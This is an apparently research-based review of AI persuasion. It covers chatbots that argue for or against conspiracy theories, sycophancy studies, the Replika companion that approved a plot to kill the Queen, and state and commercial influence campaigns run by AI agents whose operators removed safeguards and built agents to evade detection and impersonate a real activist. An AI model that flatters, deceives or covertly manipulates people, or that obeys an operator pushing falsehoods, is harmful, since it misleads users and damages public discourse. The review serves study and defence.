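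Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the method also works in reverse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, they ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. Starting with unsure people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale.

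| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the chatbots were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, although fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. Very large shifts were more common towards disbelief than towards belief. When GPT-4o's safeguards were removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points after it argued against their theory, compared with 7% after it argued for it.

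GPT-4o's normal safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote it in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief in it fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, but most of the models tested in early 2026 did not.

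Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to spread the theories by about two-thirds, partly because it no longer argued for the theory in 15% of conversations. In the other 85%, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect, because a chatbot can mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

The experiments can't show how long the new beliefs would last, because everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then had a second conversation in which a chatbot corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This result is reassuring about people who are corrected within minutes. To learn what happens to people who are never corrected, researchers would have to leave participants misinformed, which would be unethical.

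People were also more willing to believe a theory than to promote it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share them. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Radicalisation usually involves a growing willingness to act, so this gap between belief and promotion is a reason not to assume that a change in belief will lead to a change in behaviour.

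### Agreement without a hostile operator

In all these experiments, somebody told the chatbot what to argue. A chatbot that merely agrees with its users might also make their existing views more extreme.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

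The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable chatbot or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the agreeable one felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But everyone talked to a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the less agreeable one making people doubt themselves.

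Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first of their three experiments, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o about gun control or, in a neutral control group, about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). A chatbot told to validate people's views made those views 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). One told to challenge them made views 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

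The third experiment helps explain these small changes. Agreeable chatbots made people more extreme when they gave facts supporting the person's view, whereas validation without facts mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, which would make people less likely to discount what the chatbots said.

A simple calculation shows how selective facts could divide people without anyone intending it. Someone who weighs evidence correctly updates their belief like this:

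odds after = odds before × strength of the first fact × strength of the second × …

The strength of a fact as evidence for a belief is how many times more likely a person would be to hear it if the belief were true than if it were false. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that her council is hiding a pollution report, or odds of 1.5 (60 ÷ 40). A chatbot gives her five supporting facts, and she treats each as having a strength of 1.5. Her odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5⁵, or about 11.4, so she is now about 92% sure.

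Her neighbour Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that the council is hiding nothing. The same chatbot gives him five facts that support his view, and he becomes 92% sure. He and Ann began almost in agreement and now confidently hold opposite views, although everything the chatbot told them may be true. Their mistake is to treat the facts as a fair sample. If the chatbot would have found five supporting facts whatever the truth was, each fact has a strength of 1 and neither person should have changed their estimate. The danger could grow if Ann returns with a stronger claim and the chatbot supports that too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) links a mechanism that maintains beliefs in this setting to psychological accounts of delusion.

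People who know that chatbots flatter them can correct for it, and evidence suggests that many do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

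Making the chatbot even more flattering weakened this convergence but didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot. It also made the chatbot slightly less popular, whereas people in the experiments by Rathje's team preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones. These findings are compatible if people like some agreement but find too much of it useless.

The results suggest that ordinary chatbots don't usually make people more extreme, at least in one short conversation. They are less informative about the people most at risk, because investment decisions are seldom part of someone's identity, and a person who talks to a companion chatbot every night may no longer check its answers against anything else. Convergence was also weaker among people who used AI less than once a week, which fits the idea that users have to learn to discount flattery.

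### What individual cases can show

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Earlier that month he had created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika, with which he exchanged more than 5,000 messages. Sarai replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin, and called it very wise when he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. In October 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

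The messages are strong evidence that, without anyone instructing it to, a chatbot encouraged a man who was planning to kill, but much weaker evidence that it radicalised him. The court heard that Chail had previously applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards in the hope of getting near the royal family, and the judge found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. The chatbot's encouragement might still have helped him go through with the plan, but we can't know whether he would have done so without it.

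Other cases concern practical help rather than belief. In May 2025, a man died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. A federal complaint against an alleged accomplice described records of the bomber asking an AI chat program about explosives. Those records don't show where his beliefs came from.

Even if chatbots had no effect on violence, more cases of both kinds would appear as more people used them. Conlon and Schwardmann note that ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026. If half of a country's adults use chatbots and chatbots make nobody more violent, about half of its attackers will still have used one, and the police will find the conversations on their phones. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. Even that comparison could mislead, since loneliness or delusions might lead someone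 both to use a companion chatbot and to become violent.

Single cases are most useful for revealing how a chatbot can fail. Sarai's replies showed that an agreeable companion could approve of a murder plot, and a developer could then test for that failure and try to prevent it. Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness across the 11 models. Given statements describing harmful acts, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time on average.

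### Chatbots that teach one doctrine

Indoctrination takes sustained teaching that discourages doubt, so a single persuasive conversation is not enough. Building a chatbot that gives only one side is easy, as GPT-3's answers about QAnon showed. In 2024, *Wired* reported that Gab, a social network popular with the far right, had instructed its default chatbot to believe that accounts of the Holocaust were exaggerated and that climate change was a scam. The same year, Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, described talking to a chatbot on the website Character.AI that posed as an Islamic State leader and tried to recruit him.

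These examples show that such chatbots exist, but nobody seems to have run a controlled study of people who used one for months. The eight-week experiment on basic income found little effect, but it tested occasional covert arguments, and its participants could read whatever else they liked. Costello's 2024 study showed that one conversation can change a belief for at least two months, but it moved participants towards a view they would also have met in newspapers and heard from most people they knew. Someone who picks up a fringe doctrine from a chatbot will usually meet disagreement everywhere else.

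That disagreement is probably the main protection against indoctrination by chatbot. A person can close one chatbot and ask another, so a chatbot that promotes a doctrine would be most dangerous where a sect, a school or a government can control what else its users read. The experiments described here took place in open societies, so they reveal little about such controlled settings.

### Using chatbots against extremism

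Researchers have gone furthest in testing chatbots as a remedy. A report for the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that short dialogues with AI also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. The researchers had expected these beliefs to be especially hard to change, since prejudice may drive them and they can be tied to a person's religion, ethnicity or ideology.

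Conspiracy theories also spread quickly after an attack, before investigators know much. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment run 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another run 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who suspected a conspiracy talked to a chatbot about it, read a list of known facts, or talked to a chatbot about something else.

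Compared with the unrelated conversation, the chatbot lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, roughly half the effect on older conspiracy theories. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, so the chatbot relied less on evidence than it did with older theories, and more often asked questions and urged people to wait for reliable information.

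It is less clear whether such a conversation protects people against conspiracy theories about later attacks. Two months after the first experiment, another gunman tried to kill Trump. People who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of the others of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about it. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked 872 of the participants about a later attack on a church in Michigan and found no such difference, although the debunking group scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

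The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, the closest measure to radicalisation in these studies. The chatbot had no effect on it, but average support was already near the bottom of the scale and could hardly fall further. A proper test would need participants who approve of violence. Researchers could run one ethically because they would be trying to talk people out of violence, but recruiting participants would be harder. The conversations in the 2024 study also worked best on people who trusted institutions and AI, and someone who wants to overthrow the government is unlikely to trust institutions and may not trust AI.

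## Are agents already running influence campaigns?

According to US officials, AI agents have done nearly all the work in a few real influence campaigns. Language models have done part of the work in many more. Most of these campaigns seem to have reached few people, and almost nothing is known about whether they changed anyone's mind.

### The warning about swarms

In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that AI could make influence operations larger, cheaper and harder to recognise. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

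- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies
- need little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, and detectors look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. A swarm of language-model agents could give every account its own slang, profile picture and posting times. The accounts could also spend months in a football group before any of them mentioned politics.

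Much of the danger the researchers describe comes from false consensus, the impression that many unconnected people agree. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and a fake majority is hard to refute. A fact-checker can show that a story about a minister is false, but if 500 accounts write that they have lost confidence in the minister, they make no claim about the minister that can be checked.

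False consensus also spoils a useful habit. The average judgement of a crowd can be better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently. If n people's errors are equally large on average and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the crowd's average is as informative as the average of this many independent people:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 people with a ρ of 0.1, the effective number is about 9. If one operator controls all 100 accounts, ρ is 1 and the effective number is also 1. A reader who mistakes the accounts for 100 separate people will give far too much weight to what they write.

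A few fake participants could also prompt many real people to join in. One fake rioter would have been enough to restart the stalled riot in Granovetter's second crowd, and all 100 people would have taken part. Exposing the fake afterwards would not undo the damage. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms might therefore work at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins.

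The article separates documented trends from projections. The documented trends include deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of websites. The sites have few human visitors, so their main audience is probably the software that collects text for training language models. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming". CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a more recent network of fake local news sites covering 14 US states, which researchers believe was built to make chatbots favour certain candidates.

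The projections are more dramatic. One operator might run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations in wording, or drive a journalist out of public life with abuse that looks spontaneous. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms rank posts and what they earn from engagement. They also mention trends that could reduce the harm, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified news outlets.

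### Agents that ran the accounts

The strongest report of agents running whole campaigns appeared eight months later in the New York Times. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described operations that US officials and security researchers had traced to Iran, China and two private companies in Israel. The officials and researchers believed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns had state backing.

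The operators started with Chinese open models, turned off the safeguards in most cases, and used the models to build hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated what they posted. The operators presumably set the aims, but did little once the agents were running.

A reprint of the investigation, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), gives more detail on the Iranian campaign. The campaign's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities. They spread popular memes and attacks on the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026, but some of those followers may have been fake, and real ones may not have seen or believed a given post.

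One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. A US security official said that its AI agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder disputes this account in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), saying that the company was doing defensive research into how people could misuse weakly protected models. He says it bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and let agents use them to comment on posts and boost engagement, without much success. The posts for both sides don't settle the dispute, because they would make sense either in a test or in a campaign meant to inflame an argument.

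Frenkel and colleagues called the campaigns crude. Much of their evidence comes from officials who were not authorised to speak publicly, so it is hard for outsiders to check. An August report from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives their account some support. The report identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI, but gave no details. It described AI as part of systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention".

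### Fake institutions with real staff

In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind two operations that had reached further than most. In *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, it rated each from 1 to 6 on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale. A campaign gets a higher rating as it spreads to more platforms and then beyond its own accounts. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above 1 or 2, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

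OpenAI gave a 5, its highest rating so far, to a Russian operation it calls "Dark Clark". The operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed research institute in Latin America, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. They mostly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but also meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia.

ChatGPT played a small part in producing the propaganda. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior. Much of the institute's published material was original research by employees in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators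 did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents.

The high rating reflects the fact-checks and official denials that the operation provoked. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company seemed to reveal that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. The denial suggests that officials took the rumour seriously, but it doesn't show how many people believed it. Some other details come from the operators' reports to their superior, which they had reason to exaggerate.

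The Iranian operation, rated 4, invented at least seven journalists and offered their articles about the war between the United States and Iran to real publications. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles. AI helped create the journalists and their articles, but the operation relied on human editors to publish them. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a company running influence campaigns for clients, but did not name who was behind it.

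In August, OpenAI had exposed another Russian front, the International Burke Institute, whose website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts, mostly to promote the institute. Few people saw a typical post, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each.

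### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows six of them, with who Anthropic says was responsible and its Breakout ratings.

| Who ran it | What Claude did | What people did | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking organiser in the Central African Republic | Wrote radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Chose topics and talking points | 4 |
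| One person in Bangladesh | Wrote false news stories in batches | Built the software and chose the themes | 3 |
| People linked to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group | Wrote posts and impersonated a real activist | Reviewed and approved content | 2 |
| French advertising agency | Wrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | Changed political sides to suit whoever paid | 2 |
| Istanbul technology company | Built a system to run about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia | Sold access to the system | 2 |
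| One person in Kenya | Wrote political posts in batches of 50 | Supplied the messages and hashtags | 1 |

The Bangladeshi operation was highly automated. A program repeatedly asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions of images to go with them. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, so it must have run about 100 times. Another script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube a month ahead. With videos planned that early, the operation could hardly respond to its viewers, so it lacked one of the main features of a swarm. The operation scored a 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

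The operation linked to the MEK came closer. Its members shared an AI agent that kept long-term memory files, including approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. One member had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. This is more worrying than mass posting because chatbots have been most persuasive in conversation, and these people thought they were hearing from someone they knew. Anthropic could not confirm how many people the operation's other accounts had really engaged.

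Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and few people seem to have reacted to them. State media had the widest reach, through radio and television.

These cases are a skewed sample because Anthropic chose the most notable ones, which are probably more sophisticated than typical misuse. But a company can only see what people do with its own models. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some operators switch to open models when its safeguards became too much trouble, and the campaigns that the New York Times described ran on open models. AI companies may therefore be least able to see the most autonomous campaigns.

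### Influence for hire

Documents linked to GoLaxy, a private Chinese firm, became public in 2025 and gave a rare inside view of a company in this business. Two professors at Vanderbilt University published an essay about them that August. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that the documents revealed the use of AI to generate misleading content for target audiences. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes them as leaked internal documents and reports that GoLaxy seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

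Internal documents are good evidence of what a company built or planned, but much weaker evidence of how many people its campaigns reached or how much of the work its staff still did by hand. Companies that sell influence have an incentive to exaggerate it. The Istanbul company marketed its Malaysian system as "military-grade", and the system's dashboard credited it with millions of likes and views for one official's account. Anthropic could not verify those figures, but it found a request for a million artificial views for a politician's account, so a customer who judged the service by views could have been misled.

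### Is any of this a swarm?

Schroeder also led a paper on Africa that seems to contradict the New York Times investigation, which had reported a month earlier that agents handled every stage of a campaign. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there is "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale.

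The two claims are easier to reconcile once "swarm" is defined. The Africa paper distinguishes operations where people use AI to produce content, centrally managed networks of invented personas, and swarms whose agents divide up the work and adapt as they go. It treats a further step, a swarm that could revise its own goals, as speculative.

Most of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed used AI to produce content. The Malaysian system was a centrally managed network, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts moving toward the same setup, using ChatGPT to write code to log in and manage interactions on several platforms. The agents in the New York Times investigation went further by opening and running their own accounts. An agent can carry out every stage of a plan without learning from the results, and it is much less clear whether these agents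 kept consistent identities for months or changed tactics when a post failed. The campaigns were also crude, and their hundreds of agents were far fewer than the thousands of personas imagined in the January article.

Agents have probably run campaigns with little supervision, but nobody has publicly shown that a full swarm has operated at scale. This lack of evidence is less reassuring than usual, because a good swarm would be hard to recognise. Someone who sees only the posts can't easily tell whether an agent or an employee with a chatbot decided to change the message. Investigators could tell from the operator's logs, but they rarely have them.

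In the Africa paper, Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that mix people and models to come first, and regard them as the most immediate concern. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, while models would supply volume, translation and variations on a message. The evidence so far fits this well. Dark Clark had unwitting human researchers, and the operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station. Radio can carry a script written by Claude to listeners who never see a fake account. It is the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025, and only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025.

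### Does more propaganda mean more influence?

AI clearly helps people produce propaganda. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that it can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question. The gain in quality is less certain. Researchers had expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated, but *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) mainly documents an increase in speed and scale, with much of the content being "AI slop". In one state-backed campaign cited in the Africa paper, the operators published more articles after they adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility, though that is weak evidence of influence if few people were reading the articles.

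Public engagement figures don't answer DiResta's question either. In a 2025 case, OpenAI found that two of an operation's TikTok videos had 25,000 likes combined and that its main account's posts on X typically had about 10,000 views each. But the operation had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments, so some of the likes and views may have been fake too. The Breakout Scale has a related limit, since it measures how far a campaign spreads, not what people believe afterwards.

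The best-studied real operation predates generative AI. In 2016, employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues recount in the January article that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to this content. The average user in that 1% therefore saw about 230 times as much of it as the average user outside it.

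Failing to detect an effect doesn't rule out a small one. Suppose a campaign targets 1% of 10 million voters and changes the vote of one in 50 of them. That is 2,000 votes, or 0.02% of the total, which could decide a very close election. A poll of 10,000 people on an evenly divided question wouldn't detect the change, because its standard error is half a percentage point, 25 times as large. Large effects would be harder to miss, and the 2016 study is good evidence against those.

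Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could overcome some of the limits of 2016, when people had to write the posts and could only test new ideas slowly. AI would help most with a shortage of posts, but the operation's concentrated audience suggests that its problem was reach. Ten times as many posts would mostly have given the same 1% of users ten times as much to read. The French agency had the same problem in 2025, with thousands of articles and hardly any readers.

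Agents could make a bigger difference by finding new audiences. They can join communities, reply to strangers and build followings, and the Iranian accounts may have managed this on a modest scale. They can also talk with millions of voters in the way that changed opinions in experiments, which no campaign could afford to pay human staff to do. Apart from the case of the impersonated activist, the campaigns described here mostly posted messages without talking to people at length, so we can learn little from them about what would happen if agents held long conversations.

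An influence campaign may aim to spread uncertainty and distrust rather than change opinions. The 2016 operation had this among its aims. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that a platform is full of fake accounts may stop trusting the real ones. They could then dismiss genuine users as bots. Those who expose a network of fake accounts can reduce this risk by stating how few people it reached.

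## How do researchers weigh the benefits against the risks?

Simulated people could help platforms catch influence campaigns and help governments avoid bad policies. They could also help someone run such a campaign, or lead a well-meaning official to a bad decision. Nobody has measured how these effects compare, partly because attackers don't report which papers helped them. Researchers therefore rely on judgement when they weigh the benefits against the risks.

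### Simulation as a defence

Schroeder and colleagues, who warned about AI swarms in *Science*, argue that defenders need simulations. A detector is effective only if it anticipates new tactics, and defenders can't see how a real swarm makes its decisions. But they can build their own swarm and place it in an artificial network with the same follower structure, posting rhythm and feed as a real platform. They could then use the records to see which campaigns a detector misses. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that simulation "may be the only reliable window into how these systems behave".

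Both "only" and "reliable" are open to dispute. AI companies can read what operators ask their models to do, which is how Anthropic found one operation's instructions for avoiding detection. Such records describe real attackers, but they don't cover campaigns run on open models, where simulation is more useful. On reliability, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found in their Telegram study that a detector that worked perfectly on some real data did little better than chance in a simulation.

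Three of the researchers behind the *Science* article (Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and Jonas Kunst) later built the campaign simulator IO Factory with Olejnik and colleagues. The team presents it as a tool for defensive research and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). So far they have simulated only the attack, and they leave moderation, counter-campaigns and ways of preparing users to resist manipulation to future work.

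Their results still suggest how defenders might use the simulator. It divides a campaign into ten phases, including reconnaissance, the first posts and a later period of amplification. In the campaign against public institutions, trust changed most during amplification. In the campaign about Russia and eating insects, most of the change came with the first posts. If real campaigns worked this way, a moderator who waited for amplification would be too late to prevent most of the second campaign's effect. But the timing depends on how the researchers defined the phases and on their rule for how posts change beliefs.

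Attackers would learn little from the phases because Olejnik and colleagues adapted them from published descriptions of influence operations. The researchers also set how easily each simulated civilian changes their mind, which an attacker would have to estimate for real people.

A simulator that contained a good copy of a platform's detector would be more dangerous. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements, and such a copy would let them practise. Suppose the detector misses any one version of a campaign with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n versions gets through is:

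1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each version of a message independently has a 5% chance of passing the detector, an attacker who tries 50 versions has a 92% chance that at least one passes. The attacker can test all 50 privately and post only one that passed. Defenders can run the same tests to find that version first and retrain the detector. A platform should have the advantage because it has the real detector and real data, but only if it keeps the details of the detector secret.

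The defensive benefit also depends on someone acting on the results. Schroeder and colleagues point out that platforms may not want to, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. If a published simulation exposes a weakness that no platform fixes, only attackers benefit.

### Accurate enough for whom?

A government can rely on a simulation only if it predicts how people will respond to a message or a rule. A propagandist wants the same predictions, so it seems that any simulation good enough to guide policy is also good enough to guide manipulation.

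Luo and colleagues describe accurate models of human behaviour as dual-use. *HumanLLM* (2026), which presents a method for making language models imitate human psychology, including its biases, calls the problem a "Safety–Fidelity Tension". It argues that a model that faithfully simulates why people obey authority or follow a crowd is also better equipped to exploit those tendencies. Anthis and colleagues, who support simulation, accept that greater accuracy may increase the risk of misuse.

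The argument may even understate the danger, because a manipulator can tolerate more errors than a government can. Suppose that acting on a correct prediction gains G and acting on a wrong one costs L. Acting is worthwhile if the probability p that the prediction is right satisfies:

p > L ÷ (G + L)

If a failed pension reform would do four times as much harm as a successful one would do good, the ministry needs p to be above 0.8. A propagandist who posts from a disposable account might lose only a tenth as much from a failed post as they would gain from a successful one, so they need p to be only above 0.09. The propagandist could therefore start using simulations long before a careful ministry should. A government that spreads propaganda but fears exposure would need a higher p because it has more to lose. In either case, the simulation is useful only if it is better than the propagandist's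 own judgement.

A propagandist doesn't need an explanation as long as the message works, but scientists can learn from a model that predicts poorly. Granovetter's crowd model doesn't forecast any actual riot, but it explains how two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently. Zeng and colleagues argue that realistic agents may predict well yet explain little.

The dilemma is therefore most serious for forecasting. Researchers studying a mechanism can often use a simpler model that wouldn't help a propagandist much, but a ministry that wants a forecast doesn't have this option.

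Some kinds of misuse require little ability to predict people's behaviour. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) trained small models on the posts of 3,800 users per language and tested how well they predicted other users' replies. It warns that an adversary could impersonate someone convincingly after collecting 5 to 10 of their public posts.

The results support a narrower worry. The researchers measured how far each predicted reply was from the real one in meaning, with lower scores being closer. A trained English model scored 0.418 without any information about the user and 0.397 with the user's past posts and a short biography, an improvement of only 5%. Most of what the model had learned was how people reply in general. This is weak evidence that it could impersonate a particular person, but a fake account in an influence operation usually doesn't need to do that.

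### Does publishing a simulation add much?

Schroeder and colleagues say that open releases have made the technology easier to obtain, and that swarms could run millions of small tests on real users. They do not conclude that publication changes little, but someone might use these claims to argue that it does, because capable attackers already have what they need.

Good evidence supports the first premise. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns described by the New York Times ran on open models, as did the radicalisation experiment by Seckin and colleagues and the main runs of IO Factory. An attacker with a large audience can learn more from live tests on real people than from a simulator.

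This argument seems to conflict with the case for defence, because if defenders can learn something from simulation that they can't learn elsewhere, attackers can presumably learn from it too. The conflict is partly resolved because attackers already know how their own campaigns work, and defenders don't. A simulation that only shows how a swarm coordinates could therefore help defenders a great deal and attackers very little. But a simulation that shows which messages work or which campaigns escape detection could also help attackers, because they don't know that either.

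The argument is also weaker for attackers with less money or skill. Luo and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models reduce the cost and expertise needed to do harm. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* warns that people with few resources could build effective simulations, because three small models from different developers performed almost identically in English after training.

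Small gains from a published tool can add up across many attackers, so it isn't enough to ask whether the most capable ones gain much. To use invented numbers, suppose ten state-backed groups each reach a million people, and the tool lets each of them reach 1% more. That is 100,000 extra people. If the tool also lets 50 amateurs, who would otherwise have reached nobody, reach 2,000 people each, that adds another 100,000.

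A simulator would help amateurs less than a kit for running fake accounts would. Amateurs mostly lack working accounts and an audience, which a simulator doesn't provide. Even the French advertising agency that Anthropic caught had hardly any readers.

The risk also depends on what is published, because working code or a trained model saves an attacker the effort of building a system from the idea in a paper. *HumanLLM* released its data and models to support open research and advised against using the models for political messaging, but anyone who downloads them can ignore that advice.

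### Honest mistakes

Luo and colleagues conclude that simulations can cause serious harm "through both misuse and honest error". They argue that developers can't assume good intentions or rely on technical checks to catch a harmful result before a policymaker sees it. In their view, neither good intentions nor technical skill is enough to justify relying on simulations.

Mistakes in policy simulations are hard to catch because a government sees only the results of the policy it chooses. If a minister drops a plan for housing benefits because simulated tenants reacted badly, nobody finds out how real tenants would have reacted. Luo and colleagues also warn that once a simulation enters the official record, researchers may calibrate later models against it, so that the new models repeat its errors and seem to confirm them.

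Chen and colleagues, who put extremists into a simulated election, see a similar danger in their own work. People who read it as direct evidence about real societies could form false ideas about social groups, political attitudes or how people behave in a crisis.

One argument for using simulations is that even a flawed one could be better than the alternative, since officials have to base their decisions on something and data from real people contain errors too. Anthis and colleagues point out that people who refuse to take part in surveys differ from those who agree, that respondents often give answers that make them look good, and that many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate.

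This point is fair only if officials know roughly how wrong the simulation might be. In the German study of the combustion-engine phase-out, an official who saw only one version of the results would not have known how much they depended on the prompts.

Mistakes could also deprive society of the benefits of simulation. Luo and colleagues compare the risk to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which opposition to nuclear power rose and public opinion took more than forty years to recover. They think one prominent failure could do similar damage to trust in simulations.

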